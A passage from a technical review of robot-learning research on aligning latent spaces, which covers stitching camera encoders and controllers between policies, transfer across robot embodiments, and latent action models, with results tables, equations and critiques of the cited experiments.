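| 3 | 0.036 | 1.106 | 0.0082 | 0.633 |
| 16 | 0.0023 | 1.054 | 0.0055 | 0.865 |
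| 128 | 0.013 | 0.753 | 0.0071 | 0.760 |

The paper's main text reports distances between bodies of 0.0055 with alignment and 0.865 without, in a discussion of the 128-dimensional latent space. According to the appendix, these figures belong to the 16-dimensional network. For the 128-dimensional network, which was used in the stitching experiments, the distances are 0.0071 with alignment and 0.760 without. The contrast is about as large, so the mix-up doesn't affect the argument.

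The distance between bodies was not consistently larger than the distance between seeds. For the 128-dimensional aligned networks, it was 0.0071 between bodies and 0.013 between seeds. This is less surprising given that the bodies differ little and the encoder receives no joint angles, so the body can influence it only through the training signal.

The unaligned distances provide almost no evidence about whether the networks learned the same structure, because a rotation alone can produce a cosine distance of 1.

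The aligned distances are harder to interpret because Jian and colleagues report no distances between different states, the same gap as in the SAPS similarity figures. Suppose every relative representation consists of a common vector of length 1 plus a perpendicular part of length 0.1 that depends on the state. Two states whose individual parts are perpendicular then have a cosine similarity of 1/1.01, and so a distance of 0.0099. An aligned distance of 0.0071 would be a poor match in that case, but an excellent one if different states were typically 0.5 apart. The second case seems more likely, because the normalisation layer may keep the common part small and the coloured plots show that targets in different regions have different representations. The average distance between randomly chosen states would show which case applies.

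The latent distances also come from a reaching task, while the success rates for all eight stitched combinations come from pushing or picking. A reaching target is just a position, described by three numbers, but pushing and picking also involve the object's orientation and velocities. The paper gives no latent distances for the eight combinations, so it is unknown whether those that failed had poorly matched latent spaces or well-matched ones that their controllers couldn't use.

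Jian, in a later *Research Statement*, calls misaligned latent spaces the major problem for reassembled policies. The results for the UR5 and for E1 to E3 support this, but alignment did not raise the average success rate in the harder combinations. Jian adds that the approach does not yet perform satisfactorily on long tasks that require dexterity. According to the 2023 paper, relative representations don't make the latent spaces strictly identical, so some fine-tuning is necessary. The paper also notes that choosing anchors by clustering may not work for images, because two pictures of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel.

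## Exchanging camera encoders in manipulation policies

In the Policy Stitching experiments, the policy got the objects' positions from the simulator or from printed markers. *Perception Stitching* (Jian, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to policies that have to find the objects in camera images.

Each of these policies has two cameras, and each camera has its own encoder. The controller, which the paper calls the action decoder, receives a relative representation from each encoder together with the robot's measurements of its own body:

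action = controller(r₁(image 1), r₂(image 2), robot state).

The policies learn by behaviour cloning from 200 demonstrations per task. To stitch two of them, Jian and colleagues keep the first policy's controller and first encoder, and replace its second encoder with the other policy's second encoder. In one test on a physical robot, policy 1 learned to lift an object using a camera on the hand and a camera at the side. Policy 2 learned the same task using side and front cameras. The stitched policy used the hand and front cameras, a pair that neither policy had trained with.

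Only one of the controller's two image inputs is therefore new. This is a smaller change than in the driving experiments, where all of the controller's information about the road came from a new encoder.

### Matching anchors across cameras

In the lifting example, the front encoder replaces the side encoder, so the two need paired anchors. Jian and colleagues use 256 anchors per encoder and pair them by replaying recorded trajectories under the other camera, much as R3L replayed drives.

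Replay is less exact on a physical robot than in CarRacing, because someone first has to put the objects back where they started, and then an object may slip or the arm may stop slightly short. It also takes about twice as long as ordinary data collection, according to the slides for *Perception Stitching*.

Some pairs shouldn't need a replay, because two cameras in different positions can film the same movement at once, and software can add blur or noise to an existing frame. Replay is harder to avoid when the experimenter buys a new camera after collecting the data or wants to compare two lenses in exactly the same position.

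### Penalising covariance between latent dimensions

Jian and colleagues also add a term to the training loss that discourages different latent dimensions from varying together. For a batch of N images, let zᵢₖ be the k-th latent number for image i, and let z̄ₖ be the mean of that number over the batch. The covariance of dimensions k and l is

Cₖₗ = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (zᵢₖ − z̄ₖ)(zᵢₗ − z̄ₗ).

With the usual squared penalty, the total loss is

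L = L_imitation + λ Σ Cₖₗ², summed over all k ≠ l,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The team calls this disentanglement and describes the resulting features as independent. Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence, though. A number that is equally likely to be positive or negative has zero covariance with its own square, even though the first completely determines the second.

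One possible reason such a penalty helps two encoders agree is that it removes duplicate dimensions. Suppose encoder A records an object's height in one latent dimension and its sideways position in another, while encoder B, trained from a different seed, records height in nine dimensions and sideways position in one. Height then counts nine times as much in every dot product between B's vectors, which affects angles in the same way as stretching the height axis by a factor of three. The two encoders' relative representations therefore disagree, as with encoder C in the earlier example. The penalty discourages the nine copies because they vary together perfectly.

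But B could also satisfy the penalty by merging the nine copies into one dimension with three times the range. This merge is a rotation of the latent space, so B's cosine similarities don't change and still differ from A's. A suitable rotation brings the covariances of any latent space to zero, so the penalty can reach zero without making two encoders' relative representations any more alike. The penalty helps only if training drops the extra copies instead of merging them, which is plausible if some part of the network, such as a normalisation layer, keeps the range of each dimension roughly fixed.

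### Five simulated tasks

The simulated tasks are pushing an object, lifting a cube, moving a can, stacking, and opening a door. Jian and colleagues tested each task under seven visual changes, including new camera positions, a fisheye lens, a partly masked lens, blur and random noise. The table gives each task's percentage success rate, averaged over the seven changes. The unaligned baseline exchanges raw latent vectors, following the earlier modular method by Devin and colleagues.

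| Task | Full method | Without covariance penalty | Unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 97.4 | 93.3 | 33.0 |
| Lift | 91.3 | 85.4 | 18.9 |
| Can | 76.2 | 54.2 | 12.4 |
| Stack | 91.1 | 32.3 | 7.4 |
| Door | 60.1 | 26.9 | 3.6 |

Averaged over the five tasks, the unaligned policies succeeded in 15 percent of attempts. Relative representations raised this to 58 percent, and the covariance penalty to 83 percent. Both rates are far higher than the 27 percent achieved by the best combination in Policy Stitching's simulations, but here the robot and the task stay the same and one of the two encoders is already familiar.

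The penalty nearly triples the success rate for stacking but makes little difference for pushing and lifting. Without the penalty, the policies did worse at stacking than at moving the can, but with it they did better at stacking, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

These averages also can't show whether the penalty works by improving alignment. It might instead produce better policies, for instance by keeping the encoders from overfitting to 200 demonstrations, and better policies would probably also score higher after stitching. Comparing intact policies trained with and without the penalty would separate the two effects. If the penalty raised stacking scores much less for intact policies than for stitched ones, most of its benefit would have to come from better agreement between encoders.

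### When a policy without stitching does better

Jian and colleagues also compared their method with the combined-similarity approach of Cannistraci and colleagues, with Google's transformer policy RT-1, and with an ordinary policy run under the new visual conditions without stitching. Across the 35 combinations of seven visual changes and five tasks, RT-1 beat the full method in five: moving the can with masking, blur or noise, and opening the door with masking or noise. The unstitched policy also beat the full method in five: lifting with blur, moving the can with blur or noise, and opening the door with masking or noise.

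All ten of these results involve degraded images, not new camera positions. The design of the tests may explain why. In the slides' example of a blurry camera, policy 1 has a clear first camera and a blurry second one, and policy 2 has the reverse. Stitching combines the clear-camera encoders from both policies, so the stitched policy has two clear cameras. The examples with noise, masking and a broken lens have the same structure.

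The stitched policy therefore gets clearer images than either of its sources did. For an unstitched source policy, the only change is that its poor camera has become a good one. Since a sharp image contains everything a blurred version does, an encoder trained on blurred images may still work quite well. The practical problem is usually the opposite, keeping a policy trained with clear cameras working after a lens gets dirty or breaks.

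A new camera position is harder for an unstitched policy because the whole image changes, and larger models still have this weakness. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests of vision-language-action models, which are networks pretrained on internet images and text and then trained to control robots. Their success rates fell from over 90 percent to below 30 percent when the camera changed.

An alternative to stitching is to train one policy to respond the same way from every view. *PAIR* (2026) trains a single encoder to produce consistent latent vectors for the same robot posture seen from different viewpoints, and also gives it the camera's geometry. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies a similar requirement to the actions. In tests on a physical robot with cameras held out of training, this raised the success rate on a task with a headphone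 stand from 5 to 14 out of 30, and the policy succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts at closing a laptop lid, a less delicate task. The paper attributes the remaining failures to thin objects, poor visibility and views in which depth is hard to judge. Aligning latent spaces would not solve those problems either, because the information isn't in the image.

### How much the familiar camera contributes

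Because the stitched controller keeps one encoder it trained with, it might succeed by relying mostly on that encoder's camera. The hand camera alone may be enough to push or lift an object once the arm is close to it, and the controller also trained with the robot's measurements of its own body.

Keeping one familiar camera is not enough by itself when the other camera's input is unaligned. The controller in the unaligned baseline also keeps one familiar camera, but it succeeded in only 33 percent of attempts at pushing and 4 percent at opening the door.

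But a scrambled input can do harm that a missing one would not. The unaligned encoder gives the controller false information, such as that the object is on the left when it's on the right. Alignment could raise the success rate just by making the second input harmless. An aligned encoder that always output roughly the average relative representation would provide no information about the current state, but it wouldn't provide false information either.

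An experimenter could check this by fixing the second input at its average over the training data and running the rest of the policy as before. The success rate would show how well the policy performs with only the familiar camera. If it were close to 97 percent at pushing, the stitched result would provide almost no evidence about the exchanged encoder. If it were near zero, the exchanged encoder would have to be supplying information that the controller can use. The right comparison probably differs by task, since stacking requires two objects to be visible at once and one of them may leave the hand camera's view.

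Replacing all of a policy's vision avoids the problem. *UniLatent* does this for a change of robot, and *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) for autonomous driving, where a manufacturer may want to update the perception network without retraining the driving policy. The old and new networks can differ in their initial weights, their training data or their sensors. If they turn the same situation into latent vectors z₁ and z₂, the aim is to find a map T that minimises the average of

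d( policy(z₁), policy(T(z₂)) ),

where d measures the difference between two actions. Like a joining layer trained on the task, this map only has to make the actions right, so a successful replacement is weaker evidence that the two latent spaces have the same shape.

### Tests on a physical robot

Jian and colleagues ran four tests on a physical robot, with 20 attempts each. The next table shows which cameras each policy used and the success rates in percent. It also includes two of the simulated tests with new camera positions.

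| Test | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Stitched policy | Aligned | Unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, physical | Clear, broken | Broken, clear | Clear, clear | 100 | 0 |
| Push, physical | Clear, masked | Masked, clear | Clear, clear | 85 | 0 |
| Lift, physical | Hand, side | Side, front | Hand, front | 80 | 0 |
| Stack, physical | Front, left | Left, right | Front, right | 45 | 0 |
| Push, simulated | Hand, front | Close-up, side | Hand, side | 100 | 19 |
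| Door, simulated | Hand, close-up | Close-up, front | Hand, front | 49 | 0 |

The unaligned policies failed in all 80 physical attempts. The smallest gap among the four tests was in stacking, where the aligned policy succeeded 9 times and the unaligned policy never did. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that large would arise in about one in 800 such comparisons (Fisher's exact test). Alignment therefore improves success on hardware, and it does so without further training.

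Stacking also showed the largest drop from simulation to the physical robot, from an average of 91 percent to 45 percent. Errors in the replayed anchors may partly explain this, since stacking requires accurate positioning. The physical source policies may also have been weaker before stitching. An intact policy trained on the front and right cameras would be the natural comparison, because it has the same view as the stitched policy.

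The two tests with new camera positions scored lower than the two with damaged lenses. The tasks also differed, and reaching and pushing are easier than lifting and stacking whatever the camera. The scores therefore don't establish that moving a camera is the harder change, though one would expect it to be.

### Distances between the exchanged encoders

Jian and colleagues checked how well the encoders matched by comparing the second encoder of policy 1 with its replacement, the second encoder of policy 2. They projected the 256 numbers that each encoder sends to the controller onto the three directions of greatest variation, and coloured each point by the height of the robot's hand. With the full method, the two sets of points had similar shapes and orientations. For the unaligned baseline, one set looked like a rotated copy of the other.

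Policy Stitching found the same pattern for encoders of object positions, but it is more surprising here because two cameras deliver different pixels, whereas the position encoders received the same measurements. The near-rotation between the camera encoders' latent spaces suggests that training to imitate the same movements led both encoders to arrange the states similarly. However, the plots are coloured only by the height of the hand, which is easy to see from almost any angle, so they could look this similar even if the encoders represented the object's position differently.

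The team also directly measured the distances between matching states. The cosine distance was much smaller with the full method than with the baseline. The Euclidean distance was also smaller, but in some cases only slightly.

The disagreement between the two measures may only reflect the lengths of the vectors. If two vectors have the same length ℓ and a cosine distance of c, the Euclidean distance between them is

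ℓ √(2c).

A vector of 256 similarities of about 0.5 each has a length of about 8, so two such vectors with a cosine distance of 0.01 are about 1.1 apart. Two raw latent vectors of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions are only 1 apart. Euclidean distance would rank the second pair as the better match, even though the controller would receive opposite signals. Euclidean distance can compare encoders of the same kind, but it can compare aligned encoders with unaligned ones only if their vectors have similar lengths.

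### Where the policies look

Another way to compare stitched policies is to use heatmaps that mark which parts of an image influence the action. Jian and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a technique for image classifiers that shows which regions support a label. A robot policy has no labels, so they instead used l(a), the log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action a.

The last convolutional layer of an encoder produces a stack of feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern appears. Let Aᵏ be the k-th map and Aᵏᵢⱼ its value at position (i, j). Grad-CAM first works out how much each map matters, by averaging the effect of its values on l(a) over all Z positions:

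αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂l(a)/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds the maps together with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ ).

The resulting map is enlarged to the size of the image and is bright where the encoder detected patterns that make the demonstrated action more likely. Jian and colleagues made these maps for the hand and side cameras of aligned and unaligned stitched policies.

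A heatmap of this kind depends on both the encoder and the controller. The feature maps Aᵏ come from the encoder alone, but the weights αₖ come from gradients that pass back through the controller. A good encoder joined to a controller that isn't matched to its coordinates could produce a map that highlights the table instead of the cube. A bad map in the unaligned policy therefore doesn't show that its encoder missed the object, since the map is equally consistent with an encoder that found the object and a controller that couldn't use the information.

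### Whether the encoders only see

*Perception Stitching* claims in its abstract that the method disentangles perceptual knowledge from motion skills. The experiments can't establish this, because in every experiment both source policies learned the same task. An encoder could help choose the action and still be exchangeable, as long as its replacement helped in the same way.

Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, tested the separation by changing the task while keeping the scene the same. They trained a policy on one task, froze its encoder, and trained a new controller on top of it for a second task. If encoders only described the scene, the combined policy should have matched one trained on the second task from the start. On a physical arm, for example, the first task was to reach for a ball and the second was to pick it up and place it in a bucket.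 The table gives percentage success rates on the second task for a simple controller and a diffusion policy.

| Second task | Controller | Encoder frozen from first task | Whole policy trained on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly, simulated | Simple | 5 | 35 |
| Nut assembly, simulated | Diffusion | 35 | 54 |
| Sorting objects, simulated | Simple | 1 | 12 |
| Sorting objects, simulated | Diffusion | 10 | 36 |
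| Ball into bucket, physical | Simple | 0 | 70 |
| Ball into bucket, physical | Diffusion | 0 | 100 |

Each new controller was trained on the frozen encoder and could learn whatever coordinates it used, so mismatched coordinates can't explain these losses. The reaching encoder must have lacked information that the second task required, or represented it in a form the controller couldn't use, and no rotation or affine map would have fixed that.

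The statistical test in the paper is less convincing than the raw numbers. It averages the absolute difference between the two policies' results in each test environment, which is above zero even for equally good policies if they fail in different places. Two policies that each succeed half the time, independently, would have an average absolute difference of 0.5, ten times the threshold of 0.05. Most of the gaps in the table are large enough not to need the test. Adding a control with a new controller trained on a frozen encoder from the same task would be more useful, because it would measure how much freezing alone reduces performance.

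Wang and colleagues' heatmaps suggest that encoders select what the task needs and drop the rest. Given the same picture of a table, an encoder trained on reaching for a tin of spam highlighted the tin, and one trained on reaching for mugs highlighted the mugs. In the bucket task, the encoder responded to the bucket only after the robot had picked up the ball. Wang and colleagues conclude that encoders take an active part in decisions. This selection is a kind of decision, but the controller may still choose the movement. On either reading, exchanging camera encoders between policies for the same task can work well, while an encoder from a different task may have dropped information about the object that the new controller needs.

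Giving every policy the same frozen encoder, pretrained on general images, would avoid both this selection and the differences between seeds, but Wang and colleagues found that it lowers performance. Across four kinds of controller, policies with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet averaged 92 percent at moving a can, against 96 percent when the encoder was trained with the policy. At pushing a T-shaped block into position, scored by the share of the target area covered, they averaged 42 percent against 80. Fine-tuning the pretrained encoders on each task recovered most of the loss, but encoders fine-tuned separately can diverge again and would then need aligning.

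## Aligning robots with different joints, states and actions

A Panda with one joint locked is still the same model of robot, and each camera experiment used a single robot. Two arms with different numbers of joints have a more basic mismatch than different latent coordinates. Their joint readings are lists of different lengths, and a controller that outputs seven joint speeds can't drive an arm with six joints.

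There is no simple conversion between their postures either. For an arm that moves in a plane, with link lengths ℓᵢ and joint angles θᵢ, the hand is at

x = Σ ℓᵢ cos(θ₁ + … + θᵢ), y = Σ ℓᵢ sin(θ₁ + … + θᵢ).

The hand's position is a nonlinear function of the joint angles, so an affine map from one arm's angles to the other's will not generally keep the two hands in the same place. An arm with three or more links can also reach most points in infinitely many postures, so a posture of one arm has no unique counterpart in the other. The arms share the position of the hand and the objects around it, and researchers have tried several ways to build a common representation from these.

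### A feature space learned from paired movements

In *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017) first trained two simulated arms, one with three links and one with four, on easy tasks such as reaching for a target. They then paired the arms' states at each time step, assuming that both arms work at about the same speed.

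A network f turns the three-link arm's joint angles and velocities, s, into a feature vector, and a network g does the same for the four-link arm's, t. Training minimises the sum over all pairs of

‖f(s) − g(t)‖ + ‖s − D₁(f(s))‖ + ‖t − D₂(g(t))‖,

where the decoders D₁ and D₂ reconstruct each arm's state from its features. Without the decoders, f and g could match perfectly by outputting zero for every state.

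The arms never exchange parts of their policies. The three-link arm performs a new task, and the four-link arm learns it by reinforcement learning with an extra reward at each time step:

−α ‖f(s) − g(t)‖.

The four-link arm therefore gains by moving through states whose features resemble the other arm's. (The paper prints this term without the minus sign, which would reward the arm for moving differently, so the sign is probably a slip.)

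The main test was to reach through a narrow opening and press a button. The four-link arm's ordinary reward depended only on how far the button had moved, so an arm that never touched the button learned nothing. The four-link arm had no successes in 75 rounds of training without transfer, but succeeded almost every time after 7 rounds with transfer.

Part of this gain comes from having any path to follow, since the three-link arm's own reward had guided it towards the button. The choice of features also mattered. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of data that correlate most strongly, needed about four times as much experience to reach 60 percent success. Random projections did much worse. Predicting the four-link arm's state directly from the three-link arm's also failed, probably because part of each arm's state has no equivalent in the other.

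The method also worked between an arm driven by motors at its joints and an arm pulled by three tendons, whose state consists of tendon lengths and velocities. On that pair, a quadratic version of correlation analysis did about as well as the networks, although it had failed completely on the button task. Which kinds of map work may therefore depend on the pair of robots.

Gupta and colleagues trained f and g to agree, so the agreement between f and g is not evidence that separately trained policies would represent the two arms' movements similarly.

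### Training a grid of tasks and robots together

In *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016) exchanged parts of policies. They built one encoder for each task and one controller for each robot, and trained all but one of the task-robot combinations together on the sum of their losses. They then tested the remaining combination by joining its encoder and controller, each of which had been trained only in other combinations.

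Jian and colleagues later used the same division between task and robot in Policy Stitching, except that Devin and colleagues had also given the encoder the position of the hand, which every arm has. The encoder could then learn to output something like the direction the hand should move, and the controller could convert that into joint torques.

Sharing parts doesn't guarantee that they can be recombined. A controller that trains with only three encoders might reserve a section of its input for each, and a fourth encoder would then fit none of these sections. To counter this, Devin and colleagues limited how many numbers the encoder could pass on and applied dropout, which sets a random selection of those numbers to zero during training. They report that overfitting was a problem with three robots and three tasks, but they give no scores without these measures, so the contribution of each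 is unknown.

The table shows how far the hand or the block ended up from its target in two of the missing cells, averaged over four test positions. A perfect policy would score zero.

| Missing combination | Correct encoder | Encoder for another task | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-link arm, reaching for the black block | 0.17 | 2.04 | 1.27 |
| Four-link arm, pushing a block | 0.29 | 1.17 | 1.31 |

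Both combinations worked from camera images without further training. In the reaching task, the encoder for another colour did worse than a random network, as one would expect if the controller followed the encoder's output and moved the hand to the wrong block.

The third missing cell was a three-link arm pulling a drawer sideways, and this combination failed without further training. Mismatched coordinates are a less likely cause here than in Policy Stitching, because the drawer encoder had trained with two other arms and the controller with two other tasks. The controller may never have learned the movement. With further training, the combination still learned the task faster than a new network did, even when the new network had an additional reward for approaching the drawer.

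These results come from joint training, in which the loss penalises any encoder and controller that don't work together. A successful recombination therefore shows that one representation can serve several bodies, but not that compatibility arises without being trained for. Only a successful stitch between separately trained policies can show that, because their training doesn't reward compatibility.

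The same architecture can produce very different results depending on whether its modules are trained together or separately. Jian and colleagues trained Devin's modules separately as a baseline for Policy Stitching, and the modules did badly. The comparison is rough because the robots and tasks differed from Devin's, but it suggests that a narrow interface is not enough to make modules compatible, and that Devin's original modules fitted together mainly because they had been trained together.

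### Fitting a new robot to a frozen policy

Joint training requires all the robots from the start. Wang, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation Skill Transfer using Latent Space Alignment*, instead trained a policy on one robot and fitted other robots to it afterwards. Their policy has three parts:

action = decoder(state, latent policy(encoder(state))).

The latent policy turns a latent state into a latent action, and the decoder turns that into joint commands. The encoder, policy and decoder were trained together on a simulated Panda. Training used two objectives besides the task reward. One required that a model T be able to predict the next latent state from the current latent state and action. The other required decoders to recover the Panda's original states and actions from the latent ones.

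To add a new robot, Wang and colleagues froze everything the Panda had learned and trained new encoders and decoders on random movements. They used no reward from the new robot and no paired states. Three losses took their place:

- An adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the Panda's latent states and actions from the new robot's, and the new encoders learn to make them indistinguishable.
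- A cycle-consistency loss. Translating a state or action to the other robot and back should return the original.
- A latent dynamics loss. The new robot's latent states must follow the Panda's frozen model, so that T(zₖ, aₖ) is close to zₖ₊₁.

The adversarial and cycle losses can't determine the correspondence by themselves. If both hands have moved evenly over a left-right symmetric region, an encoder that swaps left and right would produce the same overall distribution of latent states, and a second swap on the way back would restore the original state. The dynamics loss rules out the swap if both robots use the same commands, because a command to move left would move the swapped latent state to the right.

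Wang and colleagues tested the losses in that situation. They took a Panda policy that had learned to reach for targets using the hand's position and transferred it to a version of the same Panda that received seven joint angles. Both versions used the same commands to move the hand.

| Method | Error in hand position (cm) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.7 | 163 |
| Without the dynamics loss | 4.7 | 41 |
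| Earlier method without cycle consistency | 3.9 | 53 |
| Trained on paired states | 0.3 | 166 |
| Policy trained directly on joint angles | – | 172 |
| Random policy | – | 13 |

Unpaired data did almost as well as paired data, as long as the dynamics loss was included. Without that loss, the error was 4.7 cm. A complete swap of left and right would misplace the hand by roughly 20 cm on average in the region the team used, so the dynamics loss must have corrected subtler distortions.

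The harder tests transferred Panda policies to a Sawyer, which also has seven joints, and to an xArm6, which has six. The commands were now joint speeds, so the action encoders had to be learned too. The table compares the transferred policies' mean rewards with those of policies trained directly on the new robot.

| Task | Sawyer, transferred | Sawyer, direct | xArm6, transferred | xArm6, direct |
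|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 122 | 181 | 132 | 171 |
| Pick and place | 70 | 86 | 74 | 84 |
| Stack | 85 | 121 | 78 | 116 |

The transferred policies earned between 67 and 88 percent of the direct policies' reward. These percentages may overstate how well the method works if an arm can earn some reward without completing the task, and the comparison includes no random policy as a baseline. The transferred policies were also much less consistent. On lifting with the Sawyer, their standard deviation was 41, compared with 4 for the direct policy. One possible reason is that the dynamics loss prevents fewer mistakes when the action encoder is also learned, because a mistake in the states can cancel a matching mistake in the actions.

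On a physical xArm6, policies transferred from a simulated Panda succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at lifting and 6 of 10 at picking and placing. The failures were collisions and dropped objects. With so few attempts, the true success rate for lifting could be from about 35 to 93 percent.

The data were unpaired, but they were collected in the same way for each robot. Each robot's hand started from the same position and moved in straight lines between random points in the same box, for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. If one arm had explored only part of the box, the adversarial loss would have pushed the encoders to match different places in the box with each other.

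This method can reuse a policy on a robot with a different number of joints, but it doesn't compare two trained policies. The Sawyer and the xArm6 had no learned latent spaces of their own before the transfer. Their encoders were flexible networks with three hidden layers, trained to reproduce the Panda's latent space.

### Walking robots

In *Transferable Latent-to-Latent Locomotion Policy for Efficient and Versatile Motion Control*, Zheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used a similar three-part policy for four-legged robots. They trained it on the small Unitree A1, froze the latent policy, then trained a new encoder and decoder for each of several other robots. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they trained the new parts by reinforcement learning on the walking task itself, so the transfer was not zero-shot.

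The table shows how many training updates each method needed to reach 95 percent of its final reward.

| Robot | Ordinary network from scratch | A1 network, all weights retrained | Frozen A1 latent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go1 | 1,238 | 1,086 | 234 |
| Unitree Go2 | 1,106 | 1,140 | 279 |
| ANYmal B | 378 | 848 | 174 |
| ANYmal C | 299 | 593 | 154 |
| ANYmal D | 408 | 1,431 | 229 |
| Spot | 389 | 600 | 217 |

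The frozen policy was fastest on every robot. Its advantage in the terrain difficulty mastered was smaller, because robots had to work through the levels one at a time. On ANYmal D, it finished at a slightly lower terrain level than the network trained from scratch (5.69 versus 6.12).

The new encoder and decoder could have learned much of the skill themselves, particularly as the policy retained some ability to walk with only two latent action numbers. The frozen part therefore may not contain general knowledge of walking. Training an encoder and decoder around a frozen latent policy with random weights would show how much training on the A1 contributed. Zheng and colleagues compare their method with training from scratch and with retraining the whole network, but not with this control.

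*UniLegs* (2025) instead combines separately trained walking policies by distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the behaviour of others. Each of five robots, with four, six or eight legs, has its own specialist policy, and a single "student" network learns to imitate them all. The student achieved over 98 percent of the specialists' reward on the six- and eight-legged robots, and over 70 percent on a robot it hadn't trained with. Distillation can succeed even if the specialists have nothing in common internally.

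No one appears to have published a test that joins the encoder of one walking policy to the controller of another trained separately, even for two policies trained on the same robot with different random seeds. The result would be hard to predict from the arm experiments, because a walking robot can fall after a small error and may not be able to recover.

### Shared latent actions

Recent work on robot arms and hands mostly uses joint training. In a common design, one policy outputs latent actions, which are vectors that represent movements, and a separate decoder for each robot turns them into commands.

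Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, tested how well skills transfer between robots in this design. They used two simulated two-armed robots, one with six joints per arm and the other with seven. Each robot demonstrated three tasks that the other did not. One network learned latent actions by compressing the change from an earlier image to a later one. A single policy learned to predict these latent actions for all six tasks. Each robot then attempted the three tasks that only the other had demonstrated.

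Alvarez and colleagues also added a loss that resembles a relative representation. For latent actions zᵢ and zⱼ, it penalises

(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) − Sᵢⱼ)²,

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two recorded movements. The latent actions therefore only have to reproduce the similarities between movements, without encoding the commands of a particular robot. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What the policy predicts | Robot's own tasks | Other robot's tasks |
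|---|---|---|
| Joint commands, padded to equal length | 53.7 | 24.0 |
| Latent actions learned from images alone | 62.7 | 36.0 |
| Latent actions also trained to predict commands | 65.7 | 34.0 |
| Latent actions with similarity loss on joint movements | 66.0 | 46.0 |
| Latent actions with similarity loss on hand movements, including pairs from different robots | 69.3 | 61.3 |

Training on both robots did not by itself produce fully shared latent actions. With images alone, success fell from 63 to 36 percent when the robots swapped tasks. Success on swapped tasks was 46 percent when training compared joint movements, 53 percent when it compared hand movements instead, and 61 percent when it also included pairs from different robots. Each figure is based on 300 attempts, so the last gain is about two standard errors and less certain than the overall improvement. Adding wrist cameras slightly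 improved performance on the robots' own tasks but reduced success on swapped tasks to 46 percent, possibly because the extra views showed more of each robot's body.

The choice of action format also matters in much larger models. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model on an ARX arm, using four tasks for which the only related demonstrations came from a different robot. The model succeeded in 55 percent of attempts when hand movements were represented in the same way for all robots, but in only 7.5 percent when the robots' action lists were just padded to the same length. For these models, people create much of the correspondence between robot bodies when they design the action format.

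A shared latent space also can't supply details that one body lacks. In *Latent Action Diffusion for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation*, Bauer, Nava and Katzschmann (2025) aligned the poses of robot hands and a two-fingered gripper. They converted human hand poses into poses for each device and trained encoders to give matching poses similar latent vectors. A policy trained on data from both a hand and the gripper did up to 25 percent better than policies trained on one device, and 13 percent better on average. But the gripper's pose is a single number, its opening width, while one of the hands has 16 joint angles. Reconstructing that hand's pose from its own latent vector gave an error of 0.76, compared with 214 from the gripper's. The gripper's width indicates roughly how far the hand should close, but not what each finger should do.

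Other projects share even more of the network. *One-Policy-Fits-All* (2026) uses a single encoder and decoder for eleven hands and grippers. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) tests whether latent actions from one hand can predict the movements of another, including three hands absent from training. The errors were broadly similar to those when predicting movements of the same hand. The latent actions still contained some information about the robot's body, but much less than the encoder's feature vectors. A classifier could identify the robot from 27 percent of the latent actions and 85 percent of the feature vectors, where guessing would give 9 percent. The test only covered predicted movement, so it doesn't establish that a controller could complete a task using the latent actions.

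### Compatibility without joint training

Joint training can even make an encoder harder to reuse. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) points out that when the main network of a vision-language-action model trains with a single action head (the part that outputs commands), it may encode actions in a form that suits only that head. Training with three different heads at once made the network work better with other heads afterwards. Similarly, each encoder in Devin's grid had to work with several controllers.

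A better test of whether representations are already compatible leaves out the alignment. *UniLatent* includes such a comparison for camera images. Its main method trains an encoder on pairs of rendered images that differ only in which robot is visible, then transfers a policy from a Panda to an xArm7 and a Sawyer. The control skips the paired training and uses one frozen DINOv2 encoder, pretrained on general images, for all the robots. If the control transfers well, the encoder already ignores the robot's appearance. That wouldn't show that separately trained encoders produce compatible representations, because every robot uses the same encoder.

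Sometimes the differences between robots can be reduced enough that no alignment is necessary. In *Adapt3R*, Wilcox, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) represent the scene as a cloud of points around the robot's hand. They train a policy on a Panda arm and run it unchanged on three other arms. One version succeeded in 91 percent of simulated attempts on the Panda and 67 to 78 percent on the others. This works only if all the arms accept the same commands, and it does not show what separately trained policies would have in common.

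The missing experiment is to train one policy on a six-joint arm and another on a seven-joint arm independently, then connect the encoder of one to the controller of the other through an orthogonal or affine map. Policy Stitching's architecture would allow this, because its encoder receives no joint angles and each controller can output as many commands as its arm needs. States with matching object positions could serve as the paired anchors. Stitching between two seeds on each arm would show how much of any drop in performance came from the change of arm.

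## Why closely matched latent spaces can still give failing agents

A stitched agent can fail even when its encoder's output closely matches the latent vectors its controller learned to use. The table lists the reported similarity between matched states alongside the agents' scores. Intact agents were trained the same way as the stitched ones, with relative representations for R3L and without them for SAPS.

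| Experiment | What differed | Alignment | Cosine similarity | Stitched | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing | Seed, grass colour | SAPS | 0.92 to 0.99 | 819 | 845 |
| CarRacing | Seed, grass colour | R3L | 0.92 to 0.99 | 792 | 813 |
| CarRacing, far camera | Seed, camera, colour | SAPS | Not reported | 718 | 872 |
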